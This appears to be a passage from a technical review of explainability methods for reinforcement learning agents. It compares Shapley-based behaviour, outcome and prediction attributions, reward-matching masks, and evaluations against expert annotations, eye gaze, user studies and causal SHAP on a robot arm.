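$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G \mid S_0 = s\big], \qquad \mu_C(a \mid s') = \begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s' = s\\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

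$G$ is the return and $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ is the action probability from the discrete policy game. Since the agent behaves normally in all other states, any change in the return comes from what it does differently in $s$.

For predictions, the agent always acts on complete observations, and only the estimate has to do without some features. The characteristic function applies conditional replacement to the estimated return $\hat v$:

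$$\hat v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Running SHAP on a value function gives a prediction attribution with marginal replacement. Several earlier papers did this, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading those papers' results as explanations of behaviour. RSA2C also gives prediction attributions, because its attributions come from its critic.

### The two junctions

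The road sign example distinguishes all three. The table compares what happens when the whole sign is hidden by conditional replacement with what happens when it is visible.

| Junction | Explained quantity | Sign hidden | Sign visible | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
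| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return obtained | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, hiding the sign makes the vehicle turn left half the time. This does not change the return because both routes are equally long, so the sign is credited with influence on the turn but not on the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the journey, and the return without the sign is ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. Either feature alone restores the return to 9, so the two features share the difference of 5 equally. If the vehicle behaved like Agent A, which guesses when it cannot see the arrow, the direction would get all 5.

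The prediction attributions have a different meaning. From a distance of 10 miles, an observer can infer that the vehicle still has a long way to go, which lowers the estimate from its average of 8.5. The right-pointing arrow lowers it by the same amount, because the vehicle encounters that arrow only at the first junction.

Over the two junctions, each feature's prediction attributions average zero, but its outcome attributions average 1.25 because the baseline for outcome attributions is not an average over the visited states. A signed average of outcome attributions over many states can therefore be informative.

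### Tic-Tac-Toe, Mastermind and a small grid

In Tic-Tac-Toe, prediction attributions can be zero for every feature even when outcome attributions are not. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays optimally against an optimal opponent, so every game is a draw and the return is 0 from every state the agent visits. In one such state, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose. No square changes the predicted return, because it is an average of zeros. But if the opponent's marks were hidden, the agent might play elsewhere and lose, so the two squares holding those marks get the largest outcome attributions.

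A feature's attributions for the outcome and for the prediction can also have opposite signs. In a small version of Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive attribution for the outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. It gets a large negative attribution for the prediction because a clue of 0 would have left only BB, and the predicted return would have been higher.

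Knowing a feature's value can even reduce the return. In a five-square grid, each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +10. The optimal move is east from square 1 and north from every other square, and the features are the x- and y-coordinates. In square 2, an agent that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7. If it learns only that it is in the bottom row, square 1 becomes more likely, so this probability falls to 2/3. The y-coordinate therefore gets an outcome attribution of −0.17 in square 2, while the x-coordinate gets 0.33.

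In square 1, hiding the features on every visit reduces the return much more than hiding them for one move. An agent that knows neither coordinate goes north there with probability 6/7, but a wall blocks the way, so it stays where it is and chooses again. If the features stay hidden, it wastes six moves on average, which reduces the return from 6 to 0. If they are hidden for one move only, the return is 5.14.

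This definition is local, but Beechey and colleagues also proposed a global version in 2023. It hides a feature in every state and averages the resulting attributions over the states the agent visits. In the same grid, the x-coordinate gets 1.43 and the y-coordinate 0.64. The global version suits questions such as which parts of a vehicle's observations matter most for its driving overall.

Outcome attributions are harder to compute than the other two because they require estimating the return that the partly informed agent would receive. Estimating it separately for every state and subset of features would mean solving $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ problems. FastSVERL instead trains one value network that receives the current state, the state being explained and the subset. Beechey and Şimşek note that stored data may contain few examples of the partly informed behaviour, while collecting new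 data requires more interaction with the environment. Collecting new data with a real vehicle would mean letting it drive without seeing obstacles, so in practice this needs a simulator.

### How a changed action changes the return

With discrete actions, outcome and behaviour attributions have a simple relationship if the agent cannot return to $s$ within the same episode. Its expected return is then the average of the Q-values, weighted by the action probabilities. Because Shapley values are linear,

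$$\phi_i(\tilde v_s) = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a).$$

At the second junction, this gives each feature 9 × 0.25 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 2.5. At the first, it gives 8 × 0.25 + 8 × (−0.25) = 0. A feature's attributions to the action probabilities sum to zero, so the feature affects the return only by moving probability between actions with different Q-values. Both actions at the first junction have a Q-value of 8, so moving probability between them doesn't change the return, however large the move.

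The formula also shows why looking only at the attribution for the chosen action can mislead. In one square of another grid by Beechey and colleagues, the x-coordinate contributes more than the y-coordinate to the probability of the best move, but the two contribute equally to the return because the x-coordinate also makes the worst move more likely.

With continuous actions, the partly informed agent can draw its action from a Gaussian around the mean action $\tilde\mu_s(C)$ from the continuous policy game. Under the same condition, its expected return is

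$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[Q^\pi(s,\ \tilde\mu_s(C) + \sigma z)\big],$$

where $z$ is standard normal noise. The return need not change in proportion to the mean action, so no fixed set of weights converts behaviour attributions into outcome attributions.

Suppose the vehicle earns 1 for passing an obstacle and 0 for crashing, and it passes if it steers more than 0.5 towards the open side. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a feature moves the mean action from 0.8 to 1, the expected return hardly changes, since the vehicle would almost certainly have passed anyway. If it moves the mean from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected return rises from 0.16 to 0.84. The mean action changes by 0.2 in both cases, but the second change prevents far more crashes.

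The outcome attribution differs between the two action spaces for the obstacle with one open side, where the vehicle swerves by −1 or +1. Without the feature that shows which side is open, the discrete policy picks each side half the time and earns 0.5 on average. With the feature it earns 1, so the feature's attribution is 0.5. The continuous policy has a mean action of 0 without the feature, so it almost always crashes and earns about 0, which makes the feature's attribution about 1.

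Half of the continuous attribution comes from the averaging. A vehicle that chose one of its two usual swerves at random would earn 0.5, as the discrete policy does. The attribution also depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 1, the vehicle passes with probability 0.69 when it is given the open side and 0.31 when it is not, so the feature's attribution is only 0.38.

Beechey and colleagues suggest the Gaussian version of the outcome game in a single sentence and leave its development to future work. None of the later Shapley papers discussed so far develops it. FastSVERL explains outcomes but only for discrete actions, and Qian and colleagues attribute the policy's output, not its return. RSA2C handles continuous actions but explains predictions rather than outcomes. The Gaussian version may have been developed elsewhere, but doing so would require specifying how an agent acts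 when it sees only some of the features and its usual actions lie far apart.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already used a different approach to explain results for agents with continuous actions in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an explanation should identify the features an agent needs to obtain the same reward. Most methods look for the features it needs to take the same action, an approach the researchers call action matching.

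Yang and colleagues give two objections to action matching. First, a car that moves left by 0.12 and one that moves left by 0.15 may both avoid an oncoming car and earn the same reward, but action matching would also highlight the features that determine the difference of 0.03. Second, an agent that has to catch a ball and an agent that has to avoid one may both move right. Action matching would explain both moves in the same way, although the agents have different goals.

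The second argument is too strong. Action matching depends on how hiding part of the image changes the action, and two policies that agree on the full image can react differently when part of it is hidden. Hiding the ball to catch should affect the catching agent more, and hiding the ball to avoid should affect the other agent more. Similarly, agents A and B make the same turn at the junction but have different attributions.

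Their method, RL-in-RL, trains a second network to produce a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The trained policy receives the image multiplied by the mask, and the environment returns a reward for the resulting action. The mask should keep this reward close to the one for the full image. Because the reward function cannot be differentiated, the mask network cannot learn by ordinary gradient descent on the difference, so PPO trains it to maximise

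$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-D\big(R(s,\pi(s)),\ R(s,\pi(s \odot m))\big)\Big] - \alpha\,\lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two rewards. Without the last term, a mask of all ones would be a perfect solution and would explain nothing. The term penalises large masks, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Each training episode lasts one step, so that both actions start from the same state.

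A longer version compares the discounted rewards over $K$ steps. The policy receives the masked image for the first action and full images afterwards, much as in the outcome game. The method produces a single mask that preserves the reward, rather than dividing the return among the features. The mask has no sign, so it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward. Masked pixels turn black, so the method has the usual weakness of placeholders.

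### Results on Atari and Duckietown

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, which have discrete actions, and on Duckietown, a driving simulator with two continuous actions, forward speed and steering. In three Atari games, they ran the policy with only masked images as input. The table shows average returns over five random seeds.

| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Perturbation | Gradient |
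|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| SpaceInvaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Reward matching and action matching performed about equally well. The lower returns of the other two methods are only weak evidence about their quality as explanations, since neither learned its map with the aim of keeping the policy working on masked images.

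Rewards are also rare in some of these games; in Pong, only 1.4% of steps had a nonzero reward. On most of the remaining steps, the reward would probably be 0 whatever the agent did, so matching it for one step doesn't require highlighting the ball. The published maps for such games still look sensible, possibly because the mask network reuses the part of the trained policy that extracts features from the image.

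The two principles differed more clearly in Duckietown. Action matching highlighted all three lines on the road, the white ones on the left and right and the yellow one in the middle. Reward matching highlighted only the right line, unless the left one was the only line in view. The reward favours driving on the right side of the lane, and because the road has a constant width, the right line is enough to locate the others.

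Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time to check which ones the policy needed, averaging the results over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right one. They conclude that action matching had highlighted a redundant feature. A version of RL-in-RL that matched actions instead of rewards also highlighted the yellow line, so the difference comes from the matching principle rather than the training method.

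This is good evidence that the yellow line has little effect on the return, but not that it has little effect on the action. Another test by Yang and colleagues suggests that it does affect the action. The policy's actions on masked images differed more from its actions on full images when the yellow line was missing, and less when the road had two extra yellow lines. They take this to mean that the line helps the agent reproduce its exact position and steering. If so, action matching correctly highlighted the line as an influence on behaviour.

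They also trained a new policy on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. In their view, this policy's decisions cannot depend on something absent from its training. But a network can respond to an unfamiliar object, and that response may change the steering. The test would be more convincing if they had measured whether adding the line changed the new policy's actions.

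### Why this action was taken

A user may want to know why the agent took an action, regardless of the reward it received. If a passenger asks why the vehicle turned right at the first junction, the explanation should mention the sign. An outcome attribution gives every feature zero in this case, so it can't answer the question. Beechey and colleagues make the same point with a road sign that determines which of two equally good routes a vehicle takes. They argue that crediting the sign for the turn is justified, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that the vehicle needs the sign to perform well.

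Yang and colleagues accept part of this reply, conceding that the features found by action matching help users predict what the agent will do. They compare the features found by reward matching to a safety boundary that protects the agent's performance. In continuous control, an engineer may want to explain the 0.03 difference in steering that Yang and colleagues treat as irrelevant, for example if it makes the car weave within its lane without reducing the reward.

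## Comparing explanations with human judgement in discrete-action tasks

Yang and colleagues tested whether the yellow line matters by removing it and measuring the return. Researchers also assess explanations by comparing them with what people expect an agent to rely on, and they call the degree of match the explanation's plausibility. For agents with discrete actions, they have used four kinds of check.

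| Check | Human reference | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable game | Reasoning about which information determines the best move | High attributions fall on the information a good player would need |
| Expert annotation | Parts of the state that experts mark as important | High attributions fall on the marked parts |
| Eye gaze | Where people look while they play | The agent's saliency map resembles human visual attention |
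| User study | Participants' predictions, solutions or ratings | The explanation helps people predict the agent or solve a problem, or makes them trust it |

Solvable games, expert annotations and gaze data all show what information a person would use for the task, which may differ from what the agent uses. User studies measure how an explanation affects the people who see it, and the result depends on what they are asked to do. For example, a passenger might trust a vehicle without being able to predict its next turn, so a study that asks about trust can give a different result from one that asks for predictions.

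### Games small enough to reason through

The two-letter Mastermind game of Beechey and colleagues is small enough for a person to solve in their head. There are four possible codes, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess, a position clue gives the number of letters in the right place, and a misplaced clue gives the number of correct letters in the wrong place. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. The board has 16 features, and unfilled ones hold a special "empty" value. The table shows the features with the largest attributions in one game played by an optimal agent, with AB as the hidden code.

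| Guess | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Empty bottom row, positive | None | Empty bottom row, negative |
| BA | Position clue, positive | Position clue, positive | Position clue, negative |
| AB | Previous guess and its clues | Previous guess and its clues | Previous guess and its clues |

The attributions for the last two guesses largely match a player's reasoning. The position clue after AA narrows the codes to two, and when BA has both letters in the wrong place, only AB is left. A player can also check the negative prediction attribution of the clue after AA. With two codes left, the expected penalty for the remaining guesses is 0.5, whereas a clue of 0 would have reduced it to 0.

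The explanation of the opening guess is harder to reconcile with a player's reasoning, since few players would say they guessed AA because the bottom row was empty. The attribution makes sense only relative to its baseline, which is the agent's behaviour when no features are known. This agent always opens with AA and needs two guesses per game on average, so half of the boards it faces are empty. It guesses AA with probability 0.5 when no features are known, and with probability 1 when the bottom row is known to be empty. The attribution therefore shows what distinguishes the opening from later guesses, not why the agent prefers AA to another opening. The outcome attributions of zero are easier to understand, because all four openings have the same expected return.

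Beechey and colleagues explain two successive moves in a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper with two hidden mines. The first move opens square (4,2) and the second opens (4,4). For both moves, (4,2) gets the highest attribution for behaviour and for outcome. They explain that many squares help to locate one of the mines, but only the number revealed at (4,2) locates the other. A player would give the same reason for the second move. It cannot be the reason for the first, because the agent has not yet seen the number and the feature shows only that the square is closed.

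The prediction attributions are positive for open squares and negative for closed ones, as a player would expect, since a more open board usually leaves less doubt about the mines. More surprisingly, closed squares that hide mines get negative outcome attributions in the second state, although the agent can't see the mines. Beechey and colleagues explain this by the effect described earlier, that seeing a closed square makes the agent more likely to open it. This lowers the return if the square hides a mine. However, the evidence for that effect comes from the same method, not from an independent test.

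A dice game makes it possible to check every state instead of a few selected moves. The agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each decision, the game ends with probability 0.5 and pays 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. If the dice show 3 and 6, their prediction attributions are −0.22 and 0.23. Across all 36 combinations, a die has a negative attribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether a picture looks right. However, Beechey and colleagues present the pattern as an observation, not a prediction they set out to test.

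In Mastermind and Minesweeper, the researchers who designed the method also judged whether its results made sense. They call the zero prediction attributions in Tic-Tac-Toe "initially surprising" and say that many of their insights may seem "intuitive in hindsight". Someone who already knows the attributions can usually find a reason for them. In their 2023 paper's Taxi example, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the x- and y-coordinates and still published an interpretation that they later described as "not entirely incorrect". They recommend user studies for future work.

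### Chess pieces marked by experts

To build a human reference, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three experts to mark the pieces that matter for playing that move. All three experts had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) above 2,200, which is roughly master level. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it.

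Puri and colleagues tested how well different saliency methods find the marked pieces. Each method gives every piece a score, and a threshold determines which pieces count as highlighted. A low threshold highlights most of the marked pieces but also many others. They therefore drew ROC curves, which plot the share of marked pieces highlighted against the share of unmarked pieces highlighted, over all thresholds. SARFA, which highlights pieces that matter specifically for the chosen move, did better than the earlier methods by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues.

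SARFA combines specificity and relevance using their harmonic mean. On the puzzles, this matched the experts better than either part alone, and better than the arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum. If these results influenced the choice of formula, SARFA's lead over the other methods on the same puzzles may be somewhat overstated.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the paper's maps for individual positions in chess, Go and Atari games, because it covers every puzzle in the set and doesn't rely on the researchers' own impression. But a majority vote treats each piece as either important or unimportant, so a piece marked by one expert counts the same as one that nobody marked. Another limitation is that the experts explained why the move is correct, which is not necessarily how the chess engine Stockfish arrived at it.

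### Solving puzzles with a saliency map

Puri and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps help people find the right move. They gave fifteen puzzles with an average difficulty rating of 1,800 to forty players rated between 1,600 and 2,000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
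| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

With SARFA's maps, players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than without a map, and they were about 10 seconds faster. With either of the other two kinds of map, they were less accurate than with none. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps by Greydanus and colleagues often confused players because they highlighted several pieces unrelated to the solution. Players with these maps were slightly faster than players without one but wrong more often, which suggests the maps led them to wrong moves.

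The paper's description of the results doesn't fully match the table. The paper calls the maps by Iyer and colleagues marginally better than no map, but players solved less than half as many puzzles with these maps as with no map, and took about 25 seconds longer. The introduction claims that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but no comparison in the table gives either figure.

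If every player attempted every puzzle and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts, and the difference between SARFA and no map is almost three standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because attempts by the same player or at the same puzzle are not independent.

The study measures how useful the maps are as hints. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move would help players even if Stockfish had found the move in a different way.

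### Where people look

Eye tracking records what people look at while they play, whereas both chess tests ask them for a deliberate answer. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the saliency maps of Atari agents with the gaze of expert players. The gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, an existing dataset. Its players played almost frame by frame, because eye movements are rushed and inaccurate at the games' normal speed of 60 frames per second. With the extra time, they performed about 35 times better than the human players in earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning.

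Agents often end up in situations that experts avoid, so there are no gaze recordings for them. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict human gaze from four consecutive frames. On recordings held out from training, its heat maps had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze. They produced the agents' maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The comparison covered 100 frames from each of six games. For every frame, they averaged the maps of five PPO agents that differed only in their random seed. The five maps were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92.

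Guo and colleagues used two measures to compare an agent's map $P$ with the predicted human map $Q$. The correlation coefficient falls both when the agent highlights something that people ignore and when it misses something that they look at. The other measure is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\Big(\epsilon + \frac{Q(x)}{\epsilon + P(x)}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all positions in the image, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This measure mainly penalises the agent's map for missing regions that people look at. If the map puts half its weight on the human pattern and the other half on things people ignore, the divergence is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If people look at a single point and the map is blank there, the divergence is about 36. This asymmetry is deliberate, because people can keep track of an object without looking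 at it, so a region highlighted only in the agent's map may still be important.

### Training, scores and the discount factor

Before training, the agents' maps had an average correlation of 0.17 with the human maps, because even an untrained network responds to visually conspicuous objects. Training raised this to 0.32, still well below the gaze model's correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

The similarity rose with the agents' scores. As a control, Guo and colleagues compared the agents' maps with two simple models of attention, one that highlights motion and one that highlights striking colours, brightness and orientations. The table shows how strongly each kind of similarity correlated with the score during training. The sign of the divergence is reversed, so a positive number always means more similar maps went with higher scores.

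| Agent's map compared with | Similarity measured by correlation | Similarity measured by divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Human gaze model | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| Motion | 0.404 | 0.251 |
| Striking visual features | −0.258 | −0.688 |

The high correlations for gaze are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The controls at least show that the maps did not simply become more similar to everything. A comparison of agents trained with six other algorithms, including DQN, provides better evidence. Across these agents, the correlation between score and similarity to gaze averaged 0.63 over five games. Guo and colleagues left out Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the algorithms scored zero.

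The similarity between the maps and human gaze also depended on the discount factor $\gamma$, and was highest at 0.9. An agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which gives 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9, 100 for the usual 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999. In Breakout, the maps mainly highlighted the ball for agents with a discount factor of 0.9, the number of remaining lives for those with 0.9999, and both for those with 0.99.

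A discount factor of 0.9 also gave the best average score across the games. The score was 15% higher than with 0.99 in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man, although 0.99 was best in most games. In Seaquest, the maps of agents with a high discount factor highlighted the oxygen bar, which matters later, while an enemy was approaching. These maps could still be right, because good players also need to know how much oxygen they have left. But players can remember the level and rarely look at the bar, so gaze understates the importance of information that people keep in memory.

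Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose mistakes. For five of the games, they collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. If the agent's map was less similar to human gaze than usual, they concluded that the agent had probably overlooked something important. If it was more similar, they concluded that the agent had attended to the right objects but chosen a bad action. The similarity fell in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent ignored an enemy in one example. It rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one frame, the map highlighted both Ms. Pac-Man and a ghost, yet the agent ran into the ghost. But a nearby ghost probably attracts both human gaze and agent saliency, so the similarity could rise before a lost life even if the agent's perception were no better than usual.

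### From gaze to behavioural tests

Later work has continued to measure agents' saliency maps but has not compared them with people. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) describes the gaze study as one of only two earlier attempts at a systematic, quantitative analysis of these maps. Its method adds up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averages the total over a set of 50 inputs. The same inputs are used throughout training, so any change in an object's share of the saliency must come from the network.

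Beylier and colleagues check what the maps suggest by comparing agents trained under different conditions, repeating the analysis with other saliency methods and testing the agents' behaviour. In Breakout, for example, they change the colour of the bricks and measure how well agents trained with different algorithms perform. An unusual map is a reason to test the agent, whether or not a person would look at the same objects. Human judgement still has some influence because the researchers decide which objects to measure.

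### Predicting actions and rating trust

In their user study, Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to predict actions in MsPacman. The participants predicted the actions of the decision tree that ReShap fits to the PPO agent's recorded actions, not those of the agent itself. Each of the four questions gave feature values, and participants had to follow the tree's branches to an action. The study recorded answers and response times. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would fully rely on them).

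In one question, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. These features fit the tree in the earlier paper by Qian and Zhao. The tree compares feature 12 with 14,173.283, then feature 4 with 2,304.729, then feature 2 with 6,694.608. All three values are below their thresholds, so the answer is action 7.

One cannot answer this question with the tree in *ReShap*, because the tree first compares feature 13 with 0.81 and the question doesn't give a value for feature 13. The questions are therefore probably about the earlier tree. If participants worked with that tree, their answers and ratings do not apply to the one whose performance *ReShap* reports.

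Qian and colleagues chart the answers, response times and trust ratings, and conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust. They give no average accuracy or trust rating in the text. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the tree or with another explanation, so it can't show that the tree improved anything. Their methods section describes comparing gameplay clips from the original agent and its substitute, but the trust measure they report is a single rating of the tree.

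These results do not test the attributions, because the participants' task did not involve Shapley values and ReShap doesn't use them to build the tree. Anyone who can compare numbers can answer the questions without knowing the game. The 16 features are neural network outputs with no clear meaning, which Qian and colleagues list as a limitation. Participants therefore had no expectations about the features that an attribution could confirm or contradict.

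A study could test the attributions by showing one group of participants a state with its attributions, showing a second group only the state, and asking both what the agent will do next. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the attributions help participants predict the agent's actions. Chen and colleagues' voting method comes close to such a test, but it uses a formula instead of a person to predict the agent's action from the attributions.

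### Why a finite list makes scoring easy

A finite list of actions makes most of these checks easy to score. A chess puzzle has one correct move, so experts can mark a player's answer right or wrong and identify the pieces that matter for that move. Predictions of an agent's next action are also either right or wrong, and researchers can compare their accuracy with random guessing. The PPO agent in the MsPacman study takes only four different actions, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. In small games such as Mastermind, researchers can work out the best action in every state.

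The gaze comparison is an exception because it requires an agent that takes images as input, but not a finite list of actions. It compares two heat maps, and the agent's map does not single out the chosen action.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can also be too strict. In Mastermind, all four opening guesses are equally good. A participant who understands the game perfectly and predicts AB would get no credit if the agent opens with AA.

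## Comparing explanations with human judgement in continuous-action tasks

A chess expert can say which move is correct, but few people can say how much torque a robot's elbow needs at a given moment, so for continuous actions people have to make coarser judgements. Suppose a vehicle's braking depends on the distance to the car ahead. Most drivers would agree that a shorter distance should increase the braking, so they can check the sign of the attribution. They would also expect the distance to matter more than the outside temperature, so they can check the attribution's rough size. They can also check whether the attribution fits the physics, for example whether the influence of the distance grows as the gap closes. But nobody can say whether the distance should contribute 0.31 or 0.36 to the brake position, so people would not notice an error of that size.

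Even the sign of an action can be hard to judge for a robot arm. When the hand is 5 cm from its target, whether the elbow should bend or straighten depends on the angles of the other joints.

### A robot arm that moves a lever

Remman and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP, which uses interventional replacement, on an arm that must turn a lever to a target angle. The start and target angles are random, lie between −1 and 1 radians, and differ by more than 0.4 radians. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the lever is within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of the target.

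Such a reward gives the agent little to learn from, because early attempts almost always miss. Remman and colleagues therefore combined DDPG with hindsight experience replay, which stores extra copies of each attempt with the target changed to an angle the lever reached later in that attempt. The copies count as successes, so the agent learns how to reach those angles. The agent trained in a fast simulator and then in a slower, more accurate one before it controlled the physical arm.

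The state has eight features: the angles of three joints, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The action has four components. Three move the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the fourth closes the gripper if negative and opens it otherwise.

Remman and colleagues ran 15 episodes on the physical arm and picked three events to explain. In episode 1, the arm pushes the lever with a closed gripper (pushing). In episode 3, the gripper takes hold of the lever (grasping), and just afterwards the arm pulls it (pulling). They took the values for unknown features from the other 13 episodes.

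### The causal ordering

For causal SHAP, Remman and colleagues arranged the features in this order:

1. the target angle of the lever
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances
4. the current angle of the lever

Most of this follows from the mechanics. Turning a joint moves the hand, which changes its distance from the lever, and the hand can then move the lever.

They admit two weaknesses in the feature order. The target angle has no causal link to any other feature, but the software requires it to have a place in the order. They put it first so that no other feature's influence could pass through it, and relied on the algorithm to find that it doesn't affect the later groups. The order also implies that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which may not be true. The software can't let the joint angles and the gripper opening both affect the lever without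 also linking them to each other.

Both methods gave the target angle about the same attributions in all three events, as hoped. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the target is constant within an episode, so the background data contain only 13 target angles.

The paper says in one place that marginal Shapley values represent only "indirect" effects, which could confuse readers. The word should be "direct", as the abstract correctly has it, because KernelSHAP changes a feature without changing the others and so can't capture an influence that passes through another feature.

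### Pushing, grasping and pulling

The table summarises the comparison. "Credit" here means the size of an attribution, whatever its sign.

| Feature | Pushing | Grasping | Pulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | More credit from causal SHAP | Mostly more from causal SHAP | More from causal SHAP |
| Distances to the lever | More credit from KernelSHAP | Mostly more from KernelSHAP | More from KernelSHAP |
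| Current lever angle | Slightly less from causal SHAP | Lowest of all features in causal SHAP | Not discussed |
| Gripper opening | Lowest for joint movements in both | Not the lowest in either | Not discussed |

The contrast is largest in the pulling event, where KernelSHAP gives the two distances more than half of the total credit for the shoulder, the elbow and the gripper. The grasping event has exceptions to the general pattern. One joint angle gets about the same credit from both methods, and another gets more from KernelSHAP for the wrist movement.

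Some results are plausible under either method. During the push, all but one of the features have negative attributions for the gripper command, which keeps the gripper closed. The gripper opening matters little for moving the joints while the arm pushes, and more when the arm has to grip the lever. Remman and colleagues interpret the sign of the attributions only for the gripper command, and compare only their sizes for the joints.

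Remman and colleagues base their case for causal SHAP on the joint angles. The agent's first three actions move these joints, and it is difficult to control a joint without knowing its position, so the joint angles should be among the most important features. Causal SHAP assigns more importance to these angles than KernelSHAP does. They conclude that including indirect effects and knowledge of the system can produce explanations that agree better with human intuition.

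### Whose intuition, and when

The intuition is the three researchers' own. They did not ask anyone else to judge the attributions, and they did not publish a list of expected rankings before computing the attributions.

However, the expectation about the joint angles predates the comparison. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) studied a version of the agent with 20 features. They used Deep SHAP, a variant of SHAP designed for neural networks, to explain one of five episodes on the physical arm. The lever's current and target angles ranked as most important, followed by the distances. They called it "surprising" that the joint angles contributed so little, and suspected that SHAP's assumption of independent features was the cause.

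So they did not invent the expectation to suit causal SHAP, but they first stated it after a set of SHAP values had already contradicted it, and they began the second study knowing how the attributions would have to change to match it. The test would have been stronger if they had fixed the expected ranking of all eight features in advance, including the lever angle. Remman and colleagues find it "curious" that causal SHAP ranks this angle last in the grasping event, since an arm needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. KernelSHAP agrees better with intuition on this feature.

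One can also defend the large credit that KernelSHAP gives to the distances on intuitive grounds. In the simulators, the position of the lever's base changed between episodes, and the eight features do not include that position. The distances were therefore the network's only direct information about where the lever stood, so it would be reasonable for the network to rely heavily on them.

### What the ordering does to the credit

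Remman and colleagues say that causal SHAP gives the joint angles more credit because they come earlier in the ordering. A simplified arm shows how strong this effect is. It has one joint angle that fully determines one distance, and both are one unit above their averages. The network's movement command differs from its average by $a$ times the joint angle's deviation plus $b$ times the distance's deviation.

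KernelSHAP treats the two features as independent and gives the joint angle $a$ and the distance $b$. With the joint angle first in the causal ordering, setting it also sets the distance, so it changes the command by $a + b$ on its own. Setting the distance does not move the joint, so the distance changes the command only by $b$. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a+b) + a\big] = a + \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[b + 0\big] = \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

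Half of the distance's credit moves to the joint angle, whatever the network has learned. The table shows the result for $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, where the network relies mainly on the distance.

| Method | Credit for joint angle | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 3 |
| Causal SHAP, joint angle first | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal SHAP, distance first | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If $a$ and $b$ are not negative, putting the joint angle first guarantees that it gets at least as much credit as the distance. Even a network that ignored the joint angle would produce a tie. In this simplified case, the ranking that people expect results from the ordering, so it gives no information about the network.

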